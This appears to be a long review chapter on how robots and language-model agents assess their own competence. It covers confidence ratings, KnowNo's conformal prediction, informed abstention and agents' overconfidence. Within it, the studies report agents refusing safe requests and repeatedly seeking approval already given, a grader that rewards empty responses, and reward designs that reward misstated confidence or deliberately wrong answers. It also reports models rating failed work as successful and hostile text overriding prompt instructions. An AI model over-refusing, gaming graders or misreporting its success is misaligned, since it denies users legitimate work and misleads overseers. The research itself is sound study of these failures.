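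Weighing the outcomes can mislead too. Against a standard of 0, a plan with a 99% chance of +100 and a 1% chance of −2,700 scores 0.57, the same as a plan with a 10% chance of +3,300 and a 90% chance of −100. The truck would report "good" confidence in both, though the second plan falls short nine times out of ten. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and suggest rating several outcomes separately or showing how the score changes as the standard rises.

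A phrase also needs an accurate explanation. Conlon and colleagues told the people in their study that "fair" meant an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, which is true only if gains and losses are of similar size. Gains and losses were roughly similar in their task, but they can differ greatly, as in the example of the truck with the more active gang.

### Choosing which deliveries to authorise

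*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises an online experiment with 255 paid participants. Each participant supervised the simulated truck through 40 delivery problems, deciding only whether to send it on each one. Separate groups received the outcome rating, the solver rating, both or neither. Participants earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck, and lost a little for cancelling.

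Either rating strongly improved the participants' total score, and those who received both completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. Their stated trust in the truck rose slightly, and the time they took to decide hardly changed. Every group supervised the same planning program, so those who saw the ratings did better because they chose better trips for the truck, not because it drove better.

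### Sharing the driving

Supervisors often have more options than yes or no. Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long. Obstacles blocked the robot, debris could throw it off course when it drove itself, and entering a crater ended the task in failure. Participants saw only the robot's immediate surroundings and the squares it had already explored. At any time, they could switch between steering the robot and letting it drive itself, or abort the task.

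Before some groups of tasks, the robot used one of the five phrases to report its confidence, and before others it reported nothing. Some participants got phrases calculated from 100 simulated runs, and others got phrases picked at random. The robots also differed in how well they drove. Some followed a good policy, and others chose a random move about half the time. The experimenters did not tell participants which kind of robot they had.

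Teams failed significantly less often with calculated reports than with none, an effect that Conlon and colleagues call moderate. People also aborted more tasks when they had a report, perhaps because they could tell from it that the task was difficult. Their stated trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) and reliability (p = 0.25) rose slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant.

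The experimenters also measured trust through behaviour, using what they call the control proportion:

Control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the result is (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5. A value of 1 means the robot did all the driving, and −1 means the person did. With calculated reports, people did significantly more of the driving after "bad" and "very bad" than after "good" and "very good".

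Participants still left some of the driving to the robot after a poor report, and Conlon and colleagues wonder whether this shows a bias towards automation. The way participants were paid could also explain it. They started each task with five points and lost all five for a failure, three for aborting and 0.1 for each move they steered themselves. Someone who steered a whole 30-move route would keep two points, while someone who left everything to the robot would keep more than two on average if its chance of success was above 40%. Letting the robot drive could therefore be sensible even after a poor report.

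### Why stated trust need not rise much

A useful report should make a supervisor more willing to rely on the robot for some tasks and less willing for others. In the grid study, people filled in the trust questionnaire after a group of four tasks, so their answers averaged over the mix of easy and hard tasks they had seen. Good reports could therefore change every decision about who should drive while barely changing average trust. A large rise in average trust would be worrying if the robot had not improved, because it would suggest that people were reassured simply by getting a report.

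Israelsen and colleagues read the small rise in the delivery study as a sign that expectations matched the truck's real abilities. A small rise alone is weak evidence, because a report that everyone ignored would produce no rise at all. It becomes persuasive alongside the extra deliveries in one study and the lower failure rate and shift of control in the other. People in the grid study also trusted the well-driven robots more than the erratic ones, by at least one standard deviation on both scales. Conlon and colleagues note that their questionnaire may have missed part of the effect, because participants may have rated how the robot drove rather than how well it judged itself.

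The control proportion has its own weakness, because participants tended to follow the reports whether the phrases were calculated or random. Someone who takes control after a random "very bad" may have taken over from a robot that was able to cross. The measure therefore shows appropriate reliance only when the experimenter also knows how well the robot would have done. Because people tended to follow even random phrases, a robot that assesses itself inaccurately could do real harm.

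The significance tests for the grid study appear to treat its more than 1,200 tasks as independent, although they were done by 155 people who each contributed several. The p-values are therefore probably too small, which matters little for the largest effects but more for the modest ones.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Outcome assessment simulates the world as the robot's model describes it. Suppose the invented truck's model predicts that the gang will catch it on 10% of trips, but the true figure is 20%. The truck will report "good" confidence when "fair" is correct, and running more simulations won't fix that. An engineer can check each calculation, unlike a percentage that a chatbot offers when asked, but the rating will still be wrong if the calculation starts from a false assumption.

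The grid study may contain an example. Conlon and colleagues write that the robot's simulations used the good driving policy. If the simulations for the erratic robots used it too, those robots' "calculated" reports described a better driver than the participants had.

Comparing predictions with results would expose this kind of error. Israelsen and colleagues plotted one simulated trip on each of 341 road networks and found that successes were concentrated where the outcome and solver ratings were both high, which suggests that the ratings can distinguish successes from failures to some extent. But they drew each result from the same simulated distribution they used to calculate the outcome rating, so the test could not reveal a mistaken model of the gang.

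The model quality factor is meant to catch such mistakes, but it is less developed than the two factors that researchers have tested. Statistical checks exist for simple models that can be compared with recorded trips, but they are hard to construct for complicated learned models. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* included past experience as a factor in 2018, but six years later Israelsen and colleagues had only proposals for calculating it. Alignment is at a similar stage. In the delivery study, the researchers assumed that the truck had interpreted its instructions correctly and had an accurate model. A "very good" rating there meant a prediction that the truck would do well at the task as its designers had described it. The method also assumes that the robot's perception is reliable, and someone has to choose a sensible standard, which the experimenters in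 the grid study fixed at zero for everyone.

*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, presents a rival method in which the robot directly checks whether its designers' assumptions hold while it works. For the truck, one assumption might be that it can fit down every road on the map. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complicated robot depends on too many assumptions to list, and that checking them could take more computing than the planning itself. They concede that their own method has a similar limitation, because a robot can detect only what its designers built it to look for.

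Most of this evidence comes from simulations, in which participants lose a few points for a failure. Israelsen and colleagues report similar findings from two further studies, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed's *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022) and Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir's *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024). The 2024 study used a physical robot, whose successes and failures had visible consequences. Because conditions can change after a robot reports its confidence and sets off, the robot also compared its observations with its model's predictions and reassessed its chances during the task when the two differed enough.

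## Agents that stop and ask: two designs

The delivery truck's rating helped a supervisor decide whether to send it, but other designs give the agent itself a rule for when to stop and ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduces KnowNo, in which a robot asks when more than one next step is plausible according to its language model. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a different rule for software agents, called informed abstention. The agent pauses when an action lacks something it requires, such as an employee number or the user's approval, however confident the model is.

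### Turning a request into a multiple-choice question

Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind give the example of a kitchen robot whose user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model plans the robot's steps, and such models can be confidently wrong. The metal bowl could start a fire, so the robot should ask which bowl the user means.

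KnowNo measures the model's uncertainty with a multiple-choice question. The model first writes four different next steps, and the program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model then answers with a single letter, and the program reads the probability it assigns to each letter. Scoring whole sentences works less well, because a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a long plan gets a low score even if it is a good one. In a simulated test with vague quantities, such as "some blocks", the robot asked for help in 79% of trials when the program scored letters and in all of them when it scored sentences.

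### From 400 examples to a threshold

The probabilities of the letters may be badly calibrated, so the robot can't simply act whenever one exceeds 85%. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for estimating how low the probability of the right answer tends to go, based on examples where the right answer is known.

Engineers collect N scenarios and mark the correct option in each. They give each scenario a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct option. A score near 0 means that the model strongly favoured the right answer, and a score near 1 means that it almost ruled it out. The engineers sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

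k = ⌈(N + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉

where ε is the error rate they will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. It acts if exactly one option remains and asks otherwise.

Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios. With a tolerated error rate of 15%, q is the 341st smallest score, because 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. Suppose that score is 0.7, which puts the threshold at 0.3. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl and 0.10 to an unlisted option, both bowls stay on the list and the robot asks. If it gives 0.75 to the plastic bowl and 0.15 to the metal one, only the plastic bowl stays and the robot heats it without asking.

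The guarantee comes from q's rank among the 400 example scores. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among theirs, so the chance that it is no larger than q is at least 341/401, or about 85%. The correct option then has a probability of at least 1 − q and stays on the list of options.

This argument does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A worse model produces a larger q, a lower threshold and longer lists, so the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5, for instance, was biased towards the last two letters, yet it matched the better PaLM-2L at 87% correct plans in planning tests for an office kitchen. It needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L.

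Tasks with several steps need one more adjustment. If each step independently had an 85% chance of keeping the right option, a three-step task would keep it at every step only 61% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores each example task by its worst step and uses those scores to set one threshold for every step, so that the 85% applies to the whole task.

### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the correct option will be on the robot's list in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. As described so far, this guarantee holds only on average over the sets of 400 examples that the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set can put the threshold too high. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter cut, chosen so that the promised rate holds with 99% probability for the set they collected. For a 15% error rate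 and 400 examples, the cut moves from the 341st smallest score to about the 357th.

The guarantee is also an average over different kinds of request. If half the requests are clear and the right option is on the list for 98% of them, it needs to be there for only 72% of the ambiguous half to reach 85% overall. A user who tends to give ambiguous orders will get a rate closer to 72%.

To complete the task, the robot needs more than the right option on its list. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly, that the written description of the scene includes the right objects, and that the robot can carry out whichever step it or the person picks.

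The requirement that new scenarios resemble the old ones is easy to break. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested conformal prediction as a filter for false claims by language models. When the calibration claims came from a different source, the claims that passed could be less accurate than promised, especially when the promised accuracy was high. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a less visible failure, in which engineers calibrate a model while it answers alone, then deploy it where it reads other agents' answers first. The questions are the same, but the model responds to them differently, so the guarantee no longer holds. Two kitchen robots that share information would presumably need calibration examples in which they had already shared it.

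Even when the guarantee holds, a robot that doesn't ask has not necessarily understood the instruction. In one kitchen scenario, there were two drawers, and a Sprite, a Coke and a bag of chips on the counter. The robot was told to put "the soda" in "the drawer". Only one option passed the threshold, putting the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot did that, and it happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice of drawer to the language model's bias towards top drawers. A user watching would reasonably conclude that the robot knew which drawer she meant.

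### How often the robots succeeded and asked

In one physical test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods onto a blue plate and a green plate according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the prompt revealed. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them away or threw them out. Some of its instructions depended on common sense, such as a request to dispose of "it" because it was rotten, when there was an apple and a bottle of water on the counter.

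| Test | Target | Correct plans | Tasks completed | How often the robot asked | Correct plans if it never asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps | 41% |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of requests | 62% |

The plans met their targets in both tests, but the kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than the 85% target. Its plans succeeded 87% of the time and its movements about 86% of the time, which gives a combined success rate of about 75%. Its language model could not have predicted that a gripper would slip.

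Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of probability until their total passes a fixed level. When they tuned this rule to produce plans as good as KnowNo's, it asked in 72% of the sorting steps and 81% of the kitchen requests, 14 percentage points more than KnowNo in each case. In another test, the robot had two arms that each reached only part of a table, and every request was ambiguous. It asked in nine of ten physical trials and succeeded in nine, so frequent asking can simply mean that people's instructions are unclear.

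### What later versions changed

KnowNo calibrates the language model without changing it. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) instead trained the model so that the agent would need to ask less often, penalising it whenever the list contained the correct action and at least one other. They used a small model, Gemma3-1B, to move an agent around a grid of keys, balls and boxes. Before training, all six possible actions stayed on the list at every step, so the agent always asked. With a 95% target, it asked at 12.7% of steps after ordinary training and 9.7% after the new training.

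They also tried the trained model, without recalibrating it, on 80 missions with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. It got 98.1% of them right, though the guarantee does not cover new surroundings. The change was modest because the missions were of the same four types as before, so the result is weak evidence of how a robot would perform after moving from an office to a home.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped the assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. Their robot generates ten candidate movements and predicts the result of each with a learned simulator. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes the results in words and rates how well each fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Suppose a user wants a block in the hole on the side of her dominant hand. If options on both sides remain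 after the rating, the robot asks which hand is dominant. If she is left-handed and every candidate movement ends at the right-hand hole, only "none of the above" should remain, and the robot asks her to guide its arm and then learns from the correction.

This design separates doubt about the goal from doubt about ability, and answering a question aloud takes a person much less effort than steering an arm. In a task with a cup and two bins, people intervened in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they watched every run and stepped in as they saw fit, and 16% when the robot called for help because several versions of its controller disagreed. For inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single step of intervention, which understates the human effort when a robot asks many questions. They also found that having the model reason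 step by step before rating the options could make the results worse, because the model then judged almost everything ambiguous. In some tests, the robot asked nearly every time.

Other researchers have applied conformal prediction more directly to the robot's movements. *CPNav* (2026) uses it to choose a robot's actions while the robot searches for an object in unfamiliar surroundings. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concerns models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. It sets the threshold for asking by running complete tasks and checking whether they succeed, because one doubtful movement can affect everything that follows.

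### Pausing because something is missing

A software agent in a personnel office may be certain what to do and still lack something it needs. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian distinguish three kinds of gap. If a user writes "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" and the company employs Sarah Jones and Sarah Smith, the agent has a specification gap. It should say that it needs to know which Sarah is meant and the reason for the payment, and ask only for those two things.

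An agent that restarts a web server and doesn't know whether it came back has a verification gap. It should run one limited check before reporting success, and hand the problem to a person if the check fails. An authority gap arises when a request is complete but nobody has explicitly approved it. For example, an order to pay Sarah Smith $5,000 for her fourth-quarter work includes every detail needed for the payment, but the agent should still state what it is about to do and wait for approval. The organisation decides which actions need approval, without relying on the model's judgement of what is sensitive.

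In both designs, the pause blocks the next action, but the agent doesn't abandon the task. The agent keeps a record of what was missing and how it was resolved, which an operator needs to tell a justified pause from a crash.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think agents rarely stop and ask because their makers reward them for carrying on. They use the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed when proceeding isn't justified. It starts in training, where human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task. Tests of agents add to it. AgentBench, for example, grades database tasks by the final state of the table, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores the same as one that checked. Companies reinforce it by tracking how many tasks an agent completes and how few turns it takes.

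A careless grader can also reward an agent for doing nothing. On another test, τ-bench, an agent that returned only empty responses reportedly scored 38%, more than GPT-4o. Neither kind of grader can measure whether a pause was appropriate.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian put a program between the agent and its tools to detect gaps without relying on the model. When the agent tries to pay a bonus, the program checks for empty fields and blocks the payment if it finds any. It then passes the conversation to a separate copy of GPT-4o, which judges whether the user has approved the payment. Afterwards, the program checks the ledger up to five times for the new entry. The agent can't override the check for empty fields, whereas hostile text can cause a model to disregard an instruction in its prompt.

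### Safety, usability and informed refusal

A test of this design needs cases where the agent should stop and cases where it should go ahead. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian define three measures:

Safety rate = hazardous cases in which the agent stopped / all hazardous cases

Usability rate = safe cases that the agent completed without needless friction / all safe cases

Informed refusal rate = stops that named what was missing / all stops in hazardous cases

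An agent that refuses everything has a safety rate of 100% and a usability rate of 0%. The informed refusal rate distinguishes refusals that name the missing information, such as "I need the bonus amount", from generic ones, such as "please clarify".

They ran seven models through 144 simulated scenarios about personnel records and computer servers, 120 hazardous and 24 safe. The baseline prompt told the agent to work efficiently and not to delay. A second prompt asked it to avoid guessing and to check that the user wanted to go ahead with sensitive operations. The third condition added the outside checks. Each cell gives the safety rate, then the usability rate.

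| Model | Baseline | Cautious prompt | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% / 25.0% | 75.8% / 4.2% | 90.8% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
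| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2% / 54.2% | 77.5% / 66.7% | 88.3% / 83.3% |

With the cautious prompt, GPT-4o stopped in 100 of the 120 hazardous cases (83%), up from 64, but it failed to complete 23 of the 24 safe requests (96%) because it kept asking users for approval they had already given. The prompt made the model more hesitant but no better at telling hazardous cases from safe ones, so users couldn't take a pause as a sign that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same problem at baseline, even when instructed not to delay. With the outside checks, GPT-4o stopped in 90% of the hazardous cases and failed to complete only 8% of the safe ones.

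Some of that improvement may not come from the checks. The prompt in the third condition also included a new sentence telling the agent to go ahead if the user had already said yes. That sentence directly addresses GPT-4o's repeated requests for confirmation, and a run with it but without the checks would have shown how much it contributed. The scoring also differed. With the checks, a program could usually read the outcome from a code in the agent's reply. In the other two conditions, GPT-4o judged the agent's final message without seeing what the agent had done.

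With only 24 safe cases, each case moves the usability rate by about four points, so GPT-5.4-mini's gain from the outside checks over the cautious prompt is a single request. The cases also aren't independent. The 144 scenarios are 24 originals and five paraphrases of each, so the safe cases cover only about four original situations. GPT-4o's recovery from one completed request to 22 is too large to be a fluke of the small sample, but it might not carry over to a hospital or a bank. The checks don't improve both rates for every model, since Llama's completed requests fell from 22 to 18 with them.

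With the checks, safety rates ranged from 87.5% to 91%. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the shortfall from 100% to agents that refused on their own before trying to use a tool, so the checks never ran. If so, part of the shortfall doesn't reflect unsafe actions, because an agent that refuses to pay a bonus hasn't paid it. The informed refusal rate was 100% for every model under the checks, but only because the program can't block an action without naming the reason.

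### What each design misses

KnowNo asks for help only when the model is uncertain, so it won't stop a harmful action if the instruction is clear. "Delete the staging database" has one plausible reading. The model would put nearly all its probability on that reading, and an agent built like KnowNo would delete the database whether or not the person giving the order had the authority. KnowNo also treats all errors alike, using the same threshold for a choice between two sodas as for a choice between two bowls, one of which could start a kitchen fire.

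Informed abstention allows stricter rules for dangerous actions, but it can let a bad guess through. In the soda example, an agent could fill in "Coke" and "top drawer" itself and pass a check for empty fields. An approval request that named the drink and the drawer would let the user object, but few people would set up approvals for putting away drinks. Someone must also write the requirements for every tool. A small team can do that for a payroll system with a few operations, but a company with hundreds of different tools would need experts who know what each action requires and have the authority to decide it.

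The check for approval still depends on a model's judgement. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian advise showing the guard model only the user's latest message, so that hostile text elsewhere can't influence it. But in their test the guard read the whole conversation, which let it find earlier approvals but also exposed it to any hostile text the conversation contained.

A developer could combine the two designs, using KnowNo's list to catch a guessed value and the outside checks to catch a missing approval. The user would then have to answer both sets of questions.

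### What asking costs

Someone has to label calibration examples before a robot like KnowNo can start asking questions. Labeling took about an hour and a half for 400 single-step scenarios and four hours for tasks with several steps. Ren and colleagues imagine a home robot collecting its examples by interacting with its owner, who would state her true intentions during calibration, but 400 examples is a lot to ask of an owner.

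Once the robot is working, its questions can be weighed against the mistakes they prevent. In 100 kitchen requests, the robot asked 67 times and produced 25 more correct plans than it would have without asking, or about 2.7 questions for each mistake avoided. In the sorting task, if each of the three foods takes one step, the robot asked about 1.7 questions per task and raised the share of correct plans from 41% to 76%, or about five questions for each mistake avoided. Five questions may be worth asking to prevent a mistake with a wine glass, but not to keep a toy doughnut off the wrong plate.

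A stricter guarantee makes each further improvement more expensive, as Wang and colleagues found with their trained model:

| Target | Steps at which the agent asked | Missions with no questions | Correct missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% | 97.6% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 99.0% |

When the target was raised from 85% to 96%, the agent asked 13 times as many questions and its failure rate fell from 3% to 1%. The agent was already well above the 85% target, so there were few mistakes left for the additional questions to prevent.

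These calculations assume that people always answer correctly. If the kitchen robot's user picked the wrong option 5% of the time, about three more plans in every 100 would fail, lowering the robot's success rate from 87% to just under its 85% target. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, KnowNo doesn't account for how reliable the user is. The user's error rate may also depend on how often the robot asks, because someone who has approved 20 harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. Neither study can show how soon that happens or how frequent questions affect trust, because Ren and colleagues assumed that people would answer faithfully and the other test used scripted users.

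Asking too seldom also harms the user. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that when automation takes people out of a task, they lose the skill and attention they need to catch its errors. An occasional question at a moment of real uncertainty might help to preserve both. But users complain about a needless question the same day, whereas an unauthorised payment may surface months later and look like an isolated mistake. A company that adjusts its agents in response to complaints will therefore tend to make them ask less, even when the questions were worth the interruption.

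## Language-model agents that judge their own chances and their own reasoning

KnowNo and the outside checks did not rely on a language model to estimate its own chances of success. Most users have neither, so they ask the agent whether it can do a job, or read its report that the job is done. Several research groups have compared these answers and reports with the results, mostly on programming tasks, where automated tests show whether the agent succeeded.

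### Estimates before and during the work

Barkan and colleagues showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python problems and asked each model how likely it was to solve them in a single attempt. They turned off hidden reasoning because a model might otherwise solve the problem before estimating its chances. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the problems better than chance. Stronger Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

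Experience of failure helped some models. In the one-dollar contract game, each model received nine offers in a row and could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The models could all solve the same half of the problems and no others, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would have earned 50 cents per offer. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at almost the same rate and roughly broke even. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts. Its profits rose because it accepted fewer contracts, although it got no better at ranking the problems by how likely it was to solve them. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above the true rate of 50%.

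To test whether the models' choices were rational given these inflated estimates, Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model, at each level of winnings, accepted contracts it rated above some cut-off and declined those it rated lower. Nearly all the decisions fitted this pattern. Every model's cut-offs also showed some risk aversion. For example, a model that had broken even so far and accepted only contracts it rated above 70% would be treating the loss of a dollar as about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad as the gain of a dollar is good.

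Barkan and colleagues also treat every model's preference for more money over less as evidence of rationality, but their formula gives that result for any cut-off between 0% and 100%. The close fit of the cut-offs is better evidence, although the prompt made it easy for a model to be consistent by asking for the estimate and then the decision on the same line.

The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked on longer tasks, which involved fixing bugs in real software with up to 70 commands. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. Their estimates therefore separated successes from failures better in the early steps than at the start, and worse in the later steps. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models in this experiment, became much less overconfident as it worked. Models that reasoned at length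 before acting were no better at predicting their success than those that didn't.

### Reviewing finished work

A second agent might judge an agent's chances better than the agent itself does. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimate the first agent's chance of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming jobs that typically require changes to several files. The second agent gave its estimate either before the work started, when it could read the existing code but not run it, or after seeing the finished change. In another version of the review, they told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Each cell below gives the overconfidence in percentage points, then the AUROC, the measure of discrimination on which 0.5 is chance.

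| Model and true success rate | Before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex, 35% | 35 / 0.62 | 39 / 0.58 | 26 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 77 / 0.53 | 55 / 0.51 | 40 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 37 / 0.64 | 34 / 0.55 | 20 / 0.64 |

In the ordinary review, Gemini predicted 77% success for work that succeeded 22% of the time. Before the work, its estimates averaged 99%, so they could barely distinguish one task from another. When its estimates were near 100%, only about one change in five was correct.

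All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than in the ordinary review, even though the reviewer had more information. The differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change raises the reviewer's confidence. In one failed attempt, the agent added a single line to the code of Open Library, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw that the line resembled its neighbours and gave the change an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that a later step would drop the new information from the output, and gave it 25%.

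Bug-finding reviews tended to give the best calibration, at a little over twice the cost per task. GPT lowered its estimates by about the same amount on failures (12 points) as on successes (11 points), so the reviews did little to help it tell the two apart. Rescaling its ordinary estimates with a formula cut the average calibration error to 1 point, compared with 30 for bug-finding, but giving every task an estimate of 35% would have done the same. Gemini lowered its estimates by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude by 16 and 8, so the instruction to find bugs may have helped them distinguish failures from successes. Neither difference was statistically significant.

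Estimates made partway through the work fell as it went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on tasks that ended in success. But in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models' confidence rose. The working agent rated itself in that experiment, whereas in this one another copy read the record of its work. The models and tasks also differed. With these models, a supervisor couldn't have used either a rise or a fall in confidence as a reliable warning of failure.

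### Small and frontier models

Some companies want to run agents on laptops or phones, which requires small models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, a leading model with public weights, on tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone.

| Model | Success on TBLite | Overconfidence | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence |
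|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

The models' predicted chances of success on TBLite were fairly similar, at about 86%, 77% and 80% (success rate plus overconfidence). GLM-5.2's predictions were the highest, but its overconfidence was the smallest because it also solved the most tasks. On one Terminal-Bench task involving login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

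The small models were also worse at recognising which attempts had succeeded. Suvarna and colleagues had each model pick the best of 32 attempts by Qwen at every TBLite task. A random pick would have been right 42% of the time and a perfect judge 85%. GLM-5.2 was right 65% of the time, Tmax 55% and Qwen 54%. On one task, only one of Qwen's 32 attempts had worked, but Qwen rated 31 as successes.

A more capable model does not necessarily estimate its chances of success more accurately if its tasks are also harder. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, for example, overestimated its chances on open mathematical conjectures.

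### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often train models on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) identifies the drawback, which is that a model gains by guessing when it is unsure. It also gains nothing by stating its confidence accurately. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model states a confidence q along with its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

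Reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the squared error used in the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The model gets the highest average reward by reporting a confidence q equal to p, its chance of being right. If p is 60%, its average reward is 0.36 when it reports 60% and 0.27 when it reports 90%. The average reward when q = p is p², so the model also gets more reward by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

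Other penalties can encourage a model to misstate its confidence or to answer wrongly on purpose. If the penalty is the absolute difference between q and y, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by claiming 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that one published reward based on an absolute difference need not produce calibrated confidence. A logarithmic penalty does reward honest confidence in a given answer, but a model can sometimes score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer. A model that honestly reports a 50% chance earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while one that gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the Brier penalty and uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

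RLCR scores one answer at a time, but an agent may take dozens of steps, and its user wants to know at each step whether the whole attempt will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at every step and scored each number against the attempt's final outcome. In simulated household chores described in text, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 points to under 12, and the agent got no worse at the chores. The AUROC of the confidence it stated early in an attempt rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 when it was trained only to write its confidence in the right format.

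Most of the improvement came from recognising difficult tasks. From its first step, the trained agent could predict which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had more trouble distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A user could rely on its estimates more for deciding which tasks to delegate than for deciding when to step in.

A parallel experiment on recorded attempts shows that such training can look better than it is. The AUROC rose from near chance to 0.68 for household chores, 0.72 for text games and 0.85 for online shopping. But a formula that used only the number of steps and the length of the output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained model on the first two. After Hathidara removed the influence of those two clues, the trained model still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so some of the improvement was real. On the shopping tasks, the absolute-difference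 reward did about as well as the Brier reward, but this does not show that it is safe to use. AUROC measures only the order of the estimates, and a flaw in this reward would mainly affect their level.

### A correct finding and a mistaken warning

A better-calibrated agent still has to decide what to do when its own assessment counts against one of its conclusions. Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that dropping the conclusion, though the natural response, can make the agent worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

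In his example, an agent examines a widely used software library and correctly infers that an attacker could use one of the library's functions to run forbidden commands. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator points to no particular error, and this time it is wrong. The part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified has good reason to accept the warning, and does. The agent still believes that the library is vulnerable.

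In philosophers' terms, the library's code is first-order evidence because it bears directly on the question, and the warning is higher-order evidence because it concerns the quality of the agent's reasoning. Epistemic akrasia is believing something while also believing that your evidence doesn't justify it. "Akrasia" is Greek for weakness of will, as when someone smokes against his better judgement.

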